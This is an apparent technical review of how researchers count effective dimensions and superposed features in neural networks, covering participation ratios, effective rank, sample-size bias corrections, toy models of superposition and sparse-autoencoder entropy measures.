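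Stretching a single axis does change the shape. Doubling the second neuron's activations lowers the participation ratio to 1.13, even if the next layer's weights undo the doubling. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) recommends using correlations instead of covariances when the variables have arbitrary scales. This gives every neuron a variance of 1, but makes the count depend on the choice of axes again. In the example, the count from correlations is 1.22 with the original axes and 2 after the 45-degree turn, which makes the correlation zero.

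Without the first step, centring, the average activation (10, 4) acts as one very large direction, and the participation ratio falls to 1.04. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of centring. Subtracting each neuron's mean over inputs, as above, gives what they call the task dimensionality, which describes how the activations change from input to input. Subtracting each input's mean over neurons gives the neuron dimensionality, which is usually a different number. They use the task dimensionality throughout their experiments.

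A participation ratio can exceed the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. Points spread evenly around a circle can be located by angle alone, but their variance is equal in two directions, so the ratio is 2. The ratio can also fall when a direction is added. A layer with 100 directions of variance 1 has a participation ratio of 100. With one more direction of variance 100, the ratio is 200² / 10,100, or about 4, although the activations now vary in 101 directions. Massive activations can lower the ratio in this way if they vary between inputs.

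### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. A tiny singular value adds as much to the rank as a large one. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a continuous version for signal processing, called effective rank, which is the order-1 count of the singular values' shares. Effective rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank, and the two ranks are equal only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Roy and Vetterli also prove that rotations do not change the effective rank.

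Studies of networks apply this formula to different matrices. The singular values of the centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. In the two-neuron example they are in the ratio 3 to 1, while the eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 to 1:

| Shares made from | Shares | Order-1 count | Order-2 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular values of the centred activations | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 (effective rank of the activations) | 1.60 |
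| eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.38 (effective rank of the covariance matrix) | 1.22 (participation ratio) |

A covariance matrix's singular values equal its eigenvalues, so 1.75 and 1.38 are both effective ranks in Roy and Vetterli's sense, but of different matrices. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses "effective rank" for the version based on eigenvalues and describes it and the participation ratio as giving "similar characterizations" of dimensionality. The two can differ considerably, though. In Del Giudice's analysis of 30 personality scores from 617,180 people, the eigenvalue-based effective rank (order 1) was 17.5 and the participation ratio (order 2) was 10.8.

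Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of effective rank supports using eigenvalues for activation data. It relies on a theorem by L. L. Campbell about R independent random vectors with M components each. Multiplying the vectors together in every combination of components gives M^R coefficients, and for large R only K of these are needed to approximate the full product. The R-th root of K, the number of significant coefficients per vector, approaches the order-1 count of the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix. For the two-neuron layer, that count is 1.38. A count of 1.75 would instead describe data with variances in the ratio 3 to 1.

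### How sample size changes the count

The participation ratio of a language model's layer comes from a sample of inputs, and a small sample makes it too low. Chun and colleagues call the ratio computed directly from the sample the naive estimate. For P inputs, Q neurons and a true value γ, they find that on average

1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The 1/P term comes from pairing inputs with themselves. If every activation vector has length 1, for example, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of inputs. The squared dot product averages 1/γ for two different inputs, but it is always 1 for the P of the P² pairs that match an input with itself. These self-pairs add about 1/P to the average. Pairs that match a neuron with itself add 1/Q in the same way.

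The table applies the law to a layer of 4,096 neurons, first with 48 inputs and then with 483.

| True value | Naive estimate, 48 inputs | Naive estimate, 483 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 45 |
| 100 | 32 | 81 |
| 200 | 38 | 137 |
| 400 | 42 | 208 |

With 48 inputs, the naive estimate shrinks an eightfold difference in the true value to less than twofold, though it still puts the layers in the right order. The table treats the 4,096 neurons as a sample from a larger population, which makes sense for brain recordings. If we only want to measure the layer itself, the 1/Q term drops out, and with 483 inputs a true value of 100 gives a naive estimate of 83 instead of 81.

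The law assumes that P, Q and γ are large, that the activation vectors of different inputs have similar lengths, and that the same holds for the vectors of different neurons' activations across inputs. When the inputs' activation vectors differ in length, Chun and colleagues' more general formula replaces P with a smaller number, the order-2 effective count of inputs, calculated from each input's share of the total squared length. If one token in a hundred has an activation vector with 100 times the squared length of the others, a sample of 1,000 tokens has an effective size of only about 39. Reaching an effective size of 1,000 would take about 25,500 tokens with the same mix of lengths.

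### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues write the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of four activations. To correct the bias, they leave out the products that use the same input or the same neuron more often than the formula requires, because two independent draws from an unlimited population would almost never pick the same one.

For the unit-length vectors above, the correction is to average the squared dot product only over pairs of different inputs. The full version is longer because it also centres the vectors, using a mean estimated from the same sample. It needs products that involve up to four different inputs, so it requires at least four. A program can compute the sums without looping over every allowed combination. For example, the sum over unequal i and j is the sum over all i and j minus the terms where i equals j. The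 running time grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for the naive estimate.

The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. This correction estimates the two sums in the formula directly, whereas the shrinkage methods that Del Giudice recommends for small samples adjust the individual eigenvalues.

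Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on data with a known answer. They drew a random 50-component vector for each input and each neuron, and set each activation to the dot product of the two vectors plus noise. With unlimited inputs and neurons, all 50 directions would have equal variance, so the true value is 50. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, then varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges, with a slight bias for very small samples. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the bias law predicts a naive estimate of about 29.

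This test mainly examined the effect of sample size, because the noise had a variance of only 0.2, compared with 50 for the signal. The equal variances also made the data simpler than real activations. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and humans, where the true value is unknown, the corrected estimate changed least as the researchers reduced the number of images or recorded units.

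### The Llama 3 test

Chun and colleagues then applied the estimator to a pretrained Llama 3 model with 4,096 dimensions per layer. They used 483 sentences from the translation dataset FLORES+ in each of nine languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish, Kazakh and Greek. Because the sentences differ in length, they represented each one by the activations at its last token. They computed a participation ratio for each language and averaged the nine results.

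For the last layer, they drew random subsets of the sentences, 50 for each subset size, and compared four estimators. Correcting only for the sampling of inputs worked as well as correcting for both inputs and neurons, while correcting only for neurons did no better than the naive estimate. This matches the bias law, in which the term for inputs is 1/48 with 48 sentences and the term for neurons is 1/4,096, about 85 times smaller.

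They also estimated the participation ratio of every layer from a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The ratio rose towards the middle layers and fell again towards the end. The naive estimate was far too low but had the same overall profile, while the corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers. The flattening in the table above explains both results. A finding that the middle layers have the highest count may therefore hold despite the bias, but the reported size of the increase will probably be wrong.

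These counts describe only how the activations at the end of a sentence vary within one language. A count over all tokens would also include the variation within sentences. Computing one count for all nine languages together could give a very different result. If the languages' average activations lie far apart along a few directions, those directions could dominate the spectrum and lower the count, as the direction of variance 100 did above.

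### Noise biases the count upwards

Small samples lower the participation ratio because they make the large eigenvalues too large and the small ones too small. Noise such as measurement error raises it by weakening the correlations between variables, which makes them look more independent than they are. Del Giudice describes both effects for psychological data.

A model with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same text, apart from rounding, but averaging can introduce noise. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model of width 768 with eight random seeds. Oskin placed each of many tokens at a fixed position in several contexts and, for each token, averaged the resulting inputs to a layer's feed-forward block. The participation ratio of these averages measures how many directions distinguish one token from another. The ratio's mean over the first five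 layers was 98 to 107 in the five seeds that trained well and 30 to 46 in the three that trained badly. In two of the bad seeds, the ratio fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at a single layer.

Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some variation from those contexts, which adds roughly equal variance in all 768 directions. Suppose a layer has variance 1 in 100 directions and none in the other 668. Adding 0.01 to every direction raises the participation ratio from 100 to 114, and adding 0.1 raises it to 245. The context variance differed by a factor of 700 between Oskin's seeds, and Oskin argues that better models have more context variance, so this bias could create a difference between models or exaggerate a real one. Oskin also points out that the spread of sample eigenvalues biases the count in the opposite direction, most strongly for the seeds with the highest true counts.

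To correct for this, Oskin splits the contexts into two halves, averages each token's activations within each half, and computes the covariance between the two sets of averages instead of within one set. Real differences between tokens appear in both halves and remain, while noise is independent between the halves and averages out. Chun and colleagues use the same idea for brain recordings, combining two presentations of each image. In Oskin's models, the split changed the participation ratio by less than 1 for every seed, so context noise can't explain the gap between the good and bad seeds.

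Splitting the contexts removes the upward bias, but both halves contain the same tokens, so the bias from sampling a limited number of them remains. Oskin's related measurements use 512 candidate tokens. If the averages cover the same 512 and these are representative of the whole vocabulary, correcting with the bias law raises a count of 103 to about 129. This correction would slightly widen the gap between good and bad seeds.

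### Why the spectrum can't count more features than dimensions

The covariance matrix of N neurons has N eigenvalues, so its rank and any effective count of its eigenvalues are at most N. A layer of Llama 3 therefore has at most 4,096 effective directions by any such count, even if it represents more features than that.

The number of inputs also limits the naive estimate. Centred activations from P inputs have a rank of at most P − 1, so the naive estimate from 48 sentences can't exceed 47. The corrected estimate can, because it estimates a property of the unseen population. The limit set by the number of neurons remains, however much data is used.

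Layers that represent different numbers of features can have the same covariance spectrum. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents five features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each input activates one feature at random with strength 1. The variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so both eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is 2. It would also be 2 for 50 features spaced evenly around the circle, or for two independent features at right angles with equal variance. The three spectra can differ only in overall scale. Bereska and colleagues also note that effective rank and participation ratio count the significant dimensions of a representation and don't measure how many features share each neuron.

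A sparse autoencoder doesn't automatically avoid the ceiling. The directions of its latents lie in the same N-dimensional space as the activations, so a matrix of these directions has a rank of at most N, even with 100,000 latents. The same limit applies to the activations the autoencoder reconstructs.

The latents' own activations are an exception, because the autoencoder sets small or negative values to zero, and this nonlinear step can increase the rank. In the pentagon example, an autoencoder with five latents and a suitable threshold activates exactly one latent per input. The centred activations of these latents have four equal non-zero eigenvalues, so their participation ratio is 4, although the layer has only two neurons. Because exactly one latent is active each time, any four activations determine the fifth, which is why the ratio is 4 rather than 5. The extra directions appear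 because the autoencoder separates the features, and a spectral count of the original activations can't detect them.

### Dividing known concepts by effective rank

When researchers already know which concepts to look for, they can count features separately from directions. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) does this for networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Such a network repeatedly updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, then combines the nodes' vectors into one for the whole graph.

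The researchers built tasks from a known list of concepts and tested which of those concepts each network had learned. For some concepts, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction in activation space. A concept counted as learned if its probe scored at least 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each output class, they used the class's average activation vector, and counted the class as learned if the network recognised at least half of the class's examples and did not often confuse it with another class.

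They placed the directions of the k learned concepts in a matrix, one per row, and computed its effective rank from the singular values. The Superposition Index is

SI = k / effective rank

The numerator, k, is the number of concepts on the list, so the width of the layer doesn't limit it. For the pentagon, k is 5 and the effective rank is 2, giving an index of 2.5. Fifty features evenly spaced in the same plane would give 25. An index of 1 means the concepts have equally strong directions at right angles to each other.

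Pertl and colleagues first varied the width of a layer in networks that had to detect 16 classes. As the layer widened, the index fell, rose near a width of 16, then fell again. They suggest the index rose because the networks use the extra width to learn new concepts before spreading them apart. At large widths, the index for the class averages approached 1. It can't go below 1.07, because the researchers subtract the overall mean from the 16 vectors, which reduces their rank to at most 15.

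In another task, networks with 16 dimensions had to detect combinations of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons in a graph. The four concepts could easily have had separate directions, but the index was often above 1, even in networks with perfect accuracy. The researchers trained 250 networks of each of three types. When the networks averaged the node vectors, at least two concepts had almost parallel directions at the node level in 88% of graph convolutional networks, 64% of graph attention networks and 44% of graph isomorphism networks. Triangles often shared a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons.

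An index above 1 doesn't prove that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If the four concepts formed two parallel pairs at right angles to each other, the index would be 2, even though 14 of the 16 dimensions were unused. The concepts may overlap because the network computes them in similar ways. Pertl and colleagues explain that detectors for cycles of similar length reuse many of the same short walks through the graph.

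In some networks, however, the overlap was unavoidable because training left the graph vectors with a lower rank than the number of learned concepts, even when the layer was wide enough. One cause was the ReLU function, which removed a dimension whenever a neuron's input was negative for every graph. A modified function that lets small negative values through greatly reduced the number of such neurons.

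The index also ignores how the concepts are arranged. Six directions at the corners of a hexagon and six in two perpendicular bundles of three both have an effective rank of 2 and an index of 3. In the bundles, three concepts are indistinguishable by direction, while in the hexagon no two directions coincide. To capture the angles, Pertl and colleagues added a measure based on the average squared cosine between pairs of directions. This doesn't separate the two arrangements either. For k unit vectors, the average is

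(k / D_2 − 1) / (k − 1)

where D_2 is the order-2 count of the squared singular values. It is 0.4 for both the hexagon and the bundles, the lowest possible value for six directions in a plane. Telling them apart requires the individual cosines, which Pertl and colleagues also report for the cycle concepts.

The index depends on a complete list of concepts, because a concept missing from the list doesn't add to the numerator. It also counts a concept whose probe scores 0.60 as much as one detected perfectly. For a small network trained on an artificial task, researchers can write most of the list of concepts themselves. No comparable list exists for Llama 3, so its participation ratio can't be converted into features per direction this way.

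## Counting features from weights in toy networks

Researchers can get a complete list of features by choosing the features themselves. They train a small network, called the toy model of superposition, on artificial inputs that contain the chosen features. They can then count how many of those features the network represents by looking at its weights.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a long list of features into a narrow layer and then recover the list. The model has four steps:

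1. Generate an input x with n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply x by a weight matrix W with n columns and only m rows. The result, h = Wx, is the narrow layer.
3. Multiply h by the transpose of the same matrix, add a bias for each feature, and replace negative values with zero. This gives the reconstruction, ReLU(Wᵀh + b).
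4. Adjust W and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction, giving more weight to more important features.

Each column of W corresponds to one feature. If feature i has value 1 and all the others are 0, h equals column i, written w_i, so w_i is the feature's direction in the narrow layer. The length of w_i is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't.

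The simplest case of superposition has two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1). For the input (1, 0), h is 1 and Wᵀh is (1, −1). ReLU removes the −1, so the reconstruction is correct. The input (0, 1) works the same way. But for (1, 1), h is 0 and the network loses both features, so the arrangement helps only if the two features are rarely active together. Without the ReLU, the −1 would remain as an error. Elhage and colleagues found that a linear version represents only the m most important features, however sparse the features are.

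They also trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Three measures of the pentagon

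The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared column lengths. A represented feature's column adds about 1 to this sum and an unrepresented feature's adds about 0, so Elhage and colleagues use the squared norm as a rough count of represented features. Dividing it by the number of dimensions, m, gives the number of features per dimension. Five columns of length 1 in two dimensions give 5/2 = 2.5 features per dimension.

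Feature capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

For unit-length feature directions, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared dot products with every feature, including itself. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "feature dimensionality", and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls it capacity. In the pentagon, each direction makes an angle of 72° with two others and 144° with the remaining two. The squared dot products are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655, which sum to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the five capacities add up to 2.

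The total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions. To see why, let A be the sum of the matrices w_j w_jᵀ over all features, and A⁺ its (pseudo)inverse. The denominator of C_i is w_iᵀAw_i, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|w_i|⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀAw_i)(w_iᵀA⁺w_i)

Each capacity is therefore at most w_iᵀA⁺w_i. These upper limits add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. The capacities themselves can add up to less than the rank. For example, two unit vectors 45° apart in a plane have rank 2, but their capacities are 2/3 each, which add up to about 1.33.

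Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, count represented features with a participation ratio whose shares are made from the squared column lengths:

r = (Σ|w_i|²)² / Σ|w_i|⁴

For the pentagon, this count is 5²/5 = 5. It can exceed the number of dimensions, unlike the participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues, which was 2 for the same arrangement.

| Measure | Pentagon | Pentagon with all weights doubled |
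|---|---|---|
| squared Frobenius norm per dimension | 2.5 | 10 |
| capacity of each feature (total) | 0.4 (2) | 0.4 (2) |
| participation ratio of squared column lengths | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the weights multiplies the squared Frobenius norm by 4. The other two measures stay the same because the numerator and denominator of each grow by a factor of 16.

### The objection to the Frobenius measure

Critics object that this dependence on scale makes the Frobenius measure misleading in other networks. In a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling the weights of one layer doubles every class score. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged but quadruples the estimated number of features per dimension.

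The toy model doesn't have this freedom because it uses the same matrix to compress and to recover the features. Doubling W would make the recovered values four times as large before the bias is added, so training keeps the columns of represented features close to length 1.

Elhage and colleagues used the measure to compare toy networks trained on inputs of different sparsity. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 over one wide range of sparsity and near 1/2 over another. A value of 1/2 corresponds to pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The networks' vulnerability to small input changes chosen to cause large errors more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

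Even in the toy model, column lengths can differ from 1. When one feature of the pentagon is active at full strength, its two nearest neighbours receive a signal of 0.31. The network reduces this interference with a slightly negative bias and lengthens the columns to compensate. Removing the interference completely at full strength would require a bias of −0.447 and a squared length of 1.447. The Frobenius measure would then rise from 2.5 to 3.6, although the network would still represent five features.

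*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) measures superposition by the squared Frobenius norm per dimension and "representational power" by the undivided squared norm. The paper notes that the two are proportional when the number of dimensions is fixed, so finding that they rise and fall together would be uninformative.

### Where the measures disagree

The capacities of individual features can show how the features are arranged when an average does not. In the networks with 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. If k features are spread symmetrically over d dimensions that no other features use, each has a capacity of d/k, so 3/4 corresponds to a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) and 2/3 to a triangle (three features in two). Five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing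 in opposite directions along the line perpendicular to it. The Frobenius measure gives an average of 5/3 features per dimension, while the capacities are 2/3 of a dimension for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair.

Participation ratios of column lengths ignore angles. Five identical unit vectors have a ratio of 5, like the pentagon, even though the network represents all five features identically. The features' capacities would be 0.2 each, adding up to 1.

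Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that always occurred together, with independent strengths. When the features were not sparse enough, the network merged each pair and kept only the sum of the two strengths. An ideal merged pair has two parallel columns, each with a squared length of 1/2. For this pair, the participation ratio gives a count of two features, while the squared Frobenius norm gives one. The Frobenius count is arguably better, because the network has lost the difference between the two strengths.

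Some studies use a threshold on column length instead. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* treats a feature as represented if its column has a length of at least 0.01, while *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) requires a length above 1/2. The choice of threshold matters when many columns have lengths between the two. For example, if 1,000 columns have length 1 and 9,000 have length 0.1, the lower threshold gives 10,000 features and the higher one gives 1,000. The participation ratio is 1,187.

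In the networks that Liu and colleagues trained, lengths clustered near 0 and 1 when superposition was weak, so a threshold of 1/2 was natural. A count from weights depends on the training procedure as well as the features in the data. Liu and colleagues could change the count on the same data by adjusting weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, strong weight decay left roughly as many represented features as dimensions, and sometimes fewer. When they reversed the rule so that it pulled every length towards 1, the network represented nearly all 1,000 features.

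### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues studied how the number of represented features depends on the width m of the narrow layer. Their main experiment had 10,000 equally important features. Each was independently active on 0.5% of inputs, so an input had 50 active features on average, with strengths between 0 and 2. All columns started with length 1 and random directions, and training used no weight decay.

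In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although they all had the same statistics. The columns in one group kept a substantial length, while those in the other shrank almost to zero, and lengths within each group were nearly equal. Wider networks represented more features, and from a width of about 350 they represented all 10,000, with nearly equal lengths. The critical width is the smallest width at which the two groups merge. Guo and colleagues call the change a continuous phase transition because the participation ratio, r, rises to 10,000 without a jump.

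Networks that represent only some of the features still use superposition, since the number of represented features, r, was greater than the width, m, at every width tested. The ratio r/m peaked near the transition. At a width of 350, it is 10,000/350, or about 29 features per dimension. Wider networks also represent all 10,000 features, so r can't rise any further and r/m falls.

The transition results from a trade-off between two kinds of error. With these settings, leaving a feature out adds a mean squared error of about 0.0066 for that feature, whatever the width. Representing it causes interference with other features, which decreases as the layer gets wider. If E is the average number of active features and the network represents all n of them, the approximate error per feature is

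(2/3) × E² / (n × m) × ln(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 0.88/m, which equals the loss from leaving a feature out when the width m is 133. The critical width is twice that, because each additional feature also increases the interference for all the others. In general, the critical width is proportional to E log(n/E). For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is E ln(n/E), which is 265 here. Guo and colleagues report that all features are represented from a somewhat larger width, 350, but the formula is exact only when E is very large and n is much larger still.

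The number of features active at once, E, affects the critical width much more than the total number of features. With 10,000 features in total, doubling E from 50 to 100 raises the width in the formula from 265 to 461. Increasing the total to 100,000 while keeping E at 50 raises it only to 380. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, uses the same expression for the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse signal.

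To derive these results, Guo and colleagues assumed that all represented features have columns of equal length and treated the interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. They then chose the number of represented features that minimises the total error. This method predicted the experimental r well, and the critical width of the trained networks grew with E as predicted. However, the simplified formula implies that a wider spread of strengths raises the critical width, whereas a wider spread lowered it in the experiments. Solving the full approximation numerically correctly predicts this decrease.

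Well below the critical width, the reconstruction error is roughly proportional to E and changes little with width. Well above it, the error grows roughly with the square of E and falls in proportion to 1/m.

### Unequal firing rates

Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer than the rest, and the other four directions moved closer to it. Once the rare feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement changed to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature at zero. The participation ratio of squared column lengths falls from 5 to about 4 at this point.

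Guo and colleagues tested unequal firing rates with 10,000 features, of which 10 were active on average. They made the firing rate of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^ε, so a larger ε means more unequal rates. At ε = 0.2, the most common feature fires about five times as often as the average feature. Common features were more likely to be represented, and the rarest were the last to be represented as the width increased, so more unequal rates raised the critical width. They also lowered the reconstruction error, because common features took up more of the available dimensions and had less interference.

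A longer column doesn't necessarily belong to a more common feature. In narrow networks, common features have long columns and rare ones have columns near zero, but in the fully represented networks, the columns of common features were slightly shorter than those of rare ones. When Liu and colleagues pulled column lengths towards 1 during training, the most common features instead tended to have lengths above 1 and the rarer ones below 1.

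The division into represented and unrepresented features also depends on the rates not being too unequal, and was clear for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2, in a version with one active feature on average, column lengths fell smoothly from common to rare features. A participation ratio can still be computed in that case, but it no longer gives the size of a distinct group. Liu and colleagues measured token frequencies in four text datasets and found an exponent close to 1. If the frequencies of language model features have a similar exponent, they are near the limit of the range in which the division is clear.

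Even when all the columns have the same length, a few features can account for most of the activity. Suppose a network represents 10,000 features with equal column lengths, and the i-th feature fires at a rate proportional to 1/i. Every effective count computed from the squared column lengths is then 10,000. The counts computed from firing rates are much lower, about 740 at order 1 and 58 at order 2. Measuring how much the network uses its features therefore requires activations, because the weights show only which features it can represent.

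### Networks with unknown features

In a real network, the input coordinates of a layer are neurons or channels, and each may combine many features, so the columns of the layer's weight matrix are not necessarily feature directions.

The pentagon's five columns span only two dimensions, so rotating the five input coordinates can turn W into a matrix with two perpendicular columns of length 1.58 and three columns of zeros. The participation ratio of squared column lengths then falls from 5 to 2, and the capacities become 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The squared Frobenius norm per dimension stays at 2.5, but unlike the other two measures, it depends on the scale of the weights.

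*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which uses a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, explains that exact measurement is possible only in toy models because the features of trained networks are usually unknown. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, noting that these features have to be estimated. Their measure, the packing degree, counts the features that a decoder can read back, so it also requires a list of features. Bereska and colleagues first extract features with a sparse autoencoder. Applying the Frobenius measure to the autoencoder's weights would not help if all of its directions have length 1, as is common, because the squared norm would then equal the number of latents.

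Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in ordinary feed-forward networks in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, although they say there is no standard way to transfer the measure from the toy model. They trained four-layer networks on an artificial function, using either correct or randomly shuffled labels. A network that has learned a few useful features should have a few high capacities and many near zero. With 20,000 training examples, the first layer showed this pattern only with correct labels, while the final layer showed it only with shuffled labels. The network trained on correct labels had a diffuse distribution in its final layer, even though its test error was 0.0000002, compared with 6.4 for the other network.

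Göring and colleagues also found that the distribution of capacities could depend strongly on a parameter that scales the network's output during training. Multiplying all the weights in a trained layer by a constant doesn't change its capacities, but changing the output scale before training can lead the network to learn different weights.

### Tokens as features in language models

The last weight matrix of a language model, called the language-model head, provides a substitute for the missing list of features. It contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the final activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as the features and their vectors as the feature directions.

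They measured the lengths of these vectors in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, whose models range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every vector in every model had a nonzero length. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the width, they concluded that all these models are in strong superposition.

Counting the non-zero vectors here only gives the vocabulary size, which developers choose before training. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. The count also leaves out features that don't correspond to single tokens, such as the topic of a text.

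A vector's length is also weaker evidence in a language-model head than in the toy model. Adding the same vector to every token's vector changes all the scores equally, so softmax gives the same probabilities. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The participation ratio of their squared lengths is 2. Adding (1, 1) to each gives (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), which raises the ratio to 2.67 but doesn't change the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may give an unimportant token a non-zero vector so that it overlaps negatively with other tokens, which keeps the unimportant token's score low when one of the others is the right answer.

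Liu and colleagues also found that the average squared cosine between two token vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. Their theory of strong superposition predicts this, but random directions in m dimensions have the same average. In the toy model with strong superposition, prediction error falls in proportion to 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. For the language models, they fitted the part of the error that depends on width and found that it falls as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The fit supports the idea that overlapping vectors limit performance, but it can't determine the number of features, because the toy model predicts nearly the same exponent for any number well above the width.

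## Counting features with a sparse autoencoder: the entropy measure and its tests

When a network's features are unknown, the latents of a sparse autoencoder can stand in for them. Bereska and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate an effective feature count from how strongly each latent activates. They divide this count by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

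### From latent activations to a feature count

The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations x of a layer with N neurons.
2. Train an autoencoder on these activations. The encoder computes latent activations z = ReLU(Wx + b), and the decoder uses the same weights to reconstruct the layer as x′ = Wᵀz. Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λΣ|z_i|, where the second term is the L1 penalty and λ sets its strength.
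3. Add up each latent's absolute activation over the whole dataset and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the shares p_i.
4. Take the order-1 count of the shares, F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).
5. Divide by the width of the layer to get ψ = F/N.

Suppose six latents have the same shares as the units in the six-unit layer, with one at 0.5 and the other five at 0.1 each. F is then 4.47, and ψ would be 2.24 in a layer with two neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so they take a ψ above 1 as a sign of superposition.

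F is a pooled count because the sums in step 3 run over the whole dataset. For convolutional networks, which process images, Bereska and colleagues treat each position in an image as a separate input and count features across the layer's channels.

They use activations instead of weights because a dictionary can contain dead latents, which never activate but still have weights.

The link to code length is the only property they cite in favour of order 1 that distinguishes it from order 2. They argue that, by Shannon's source coding theorem, F equally used channels could carry the features without loss. Their case for order 1 therefore depends on whether the theorem applies to neurons.

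### The test on 100 toy networks

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models of superposition that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The features' sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. For each model, they trained an autoencoder with 40 latents and λ = 0.1 on 10,000 samples of the neurons' activations.

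The reference values came from the toy networks' own weights, using the matrix of dot products between feature directions. Computed from the same weights, the entropy measure and the squared Frobenius norm per neuron each had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference. When both were computed from the autoencoders alone, the entropy measure, now based on latent activations, had a correlation of 0.94. The Frobenius measure, now based on the autoencoder's weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 1 to 4, and its relationship to the reference was no longer linear.

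Bereska and colleagues blame the L1 penalty for this failure. Because the encoder and decoder share their weights, shortening a latent's weight vector also reduces its activation and therefore its penalty. The penalty thus changes the lengths that the Frobenius norm measures.

The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence for either measure because the reference comes from the same weights. In a toy network, the squared Frobenius norm and any effective count of the column lengths both roughly equal the number of represented features, so they agree almost automatically.

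The correlation of 0.94 is more informative because the autoencoder has no access to the toy network's weights. But correlation ignores scale, so a measure that always gave twice the right count would score 1. The networks also cover almost the full range of sparsity, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The result shows that the measure can distinguish very different networks, but it is weaker evidence that the measure can detect small differences.

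Very sparse toy networks can also give misleading reference values. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained networks with 20 features and 20 neurons, enough for every feature to have its own direction. In the first run, about 8% of features appeared to share directions at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% did at 0.99, because the networks had trained too little. Bereska and colleagues trained their networks to convergence, but the risk of undertraining is greatest at the sparse end of their range, where each feature appears in only one input in a thousand.

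Synthetic activations would avoid this problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates them from 16,384 chosen directions in 768 dimensions, without training a network. Researchers could compare F with an order-1 count of the true feature activations, which would test the size of F as well as its ranking.

The correlation in the toy networks stayed high for most dictionary sizes and penalties. It fell when the penalty was strong enough to suppress features, when the dictionary was too small to hold them all, and when a very large dictionary split them up.

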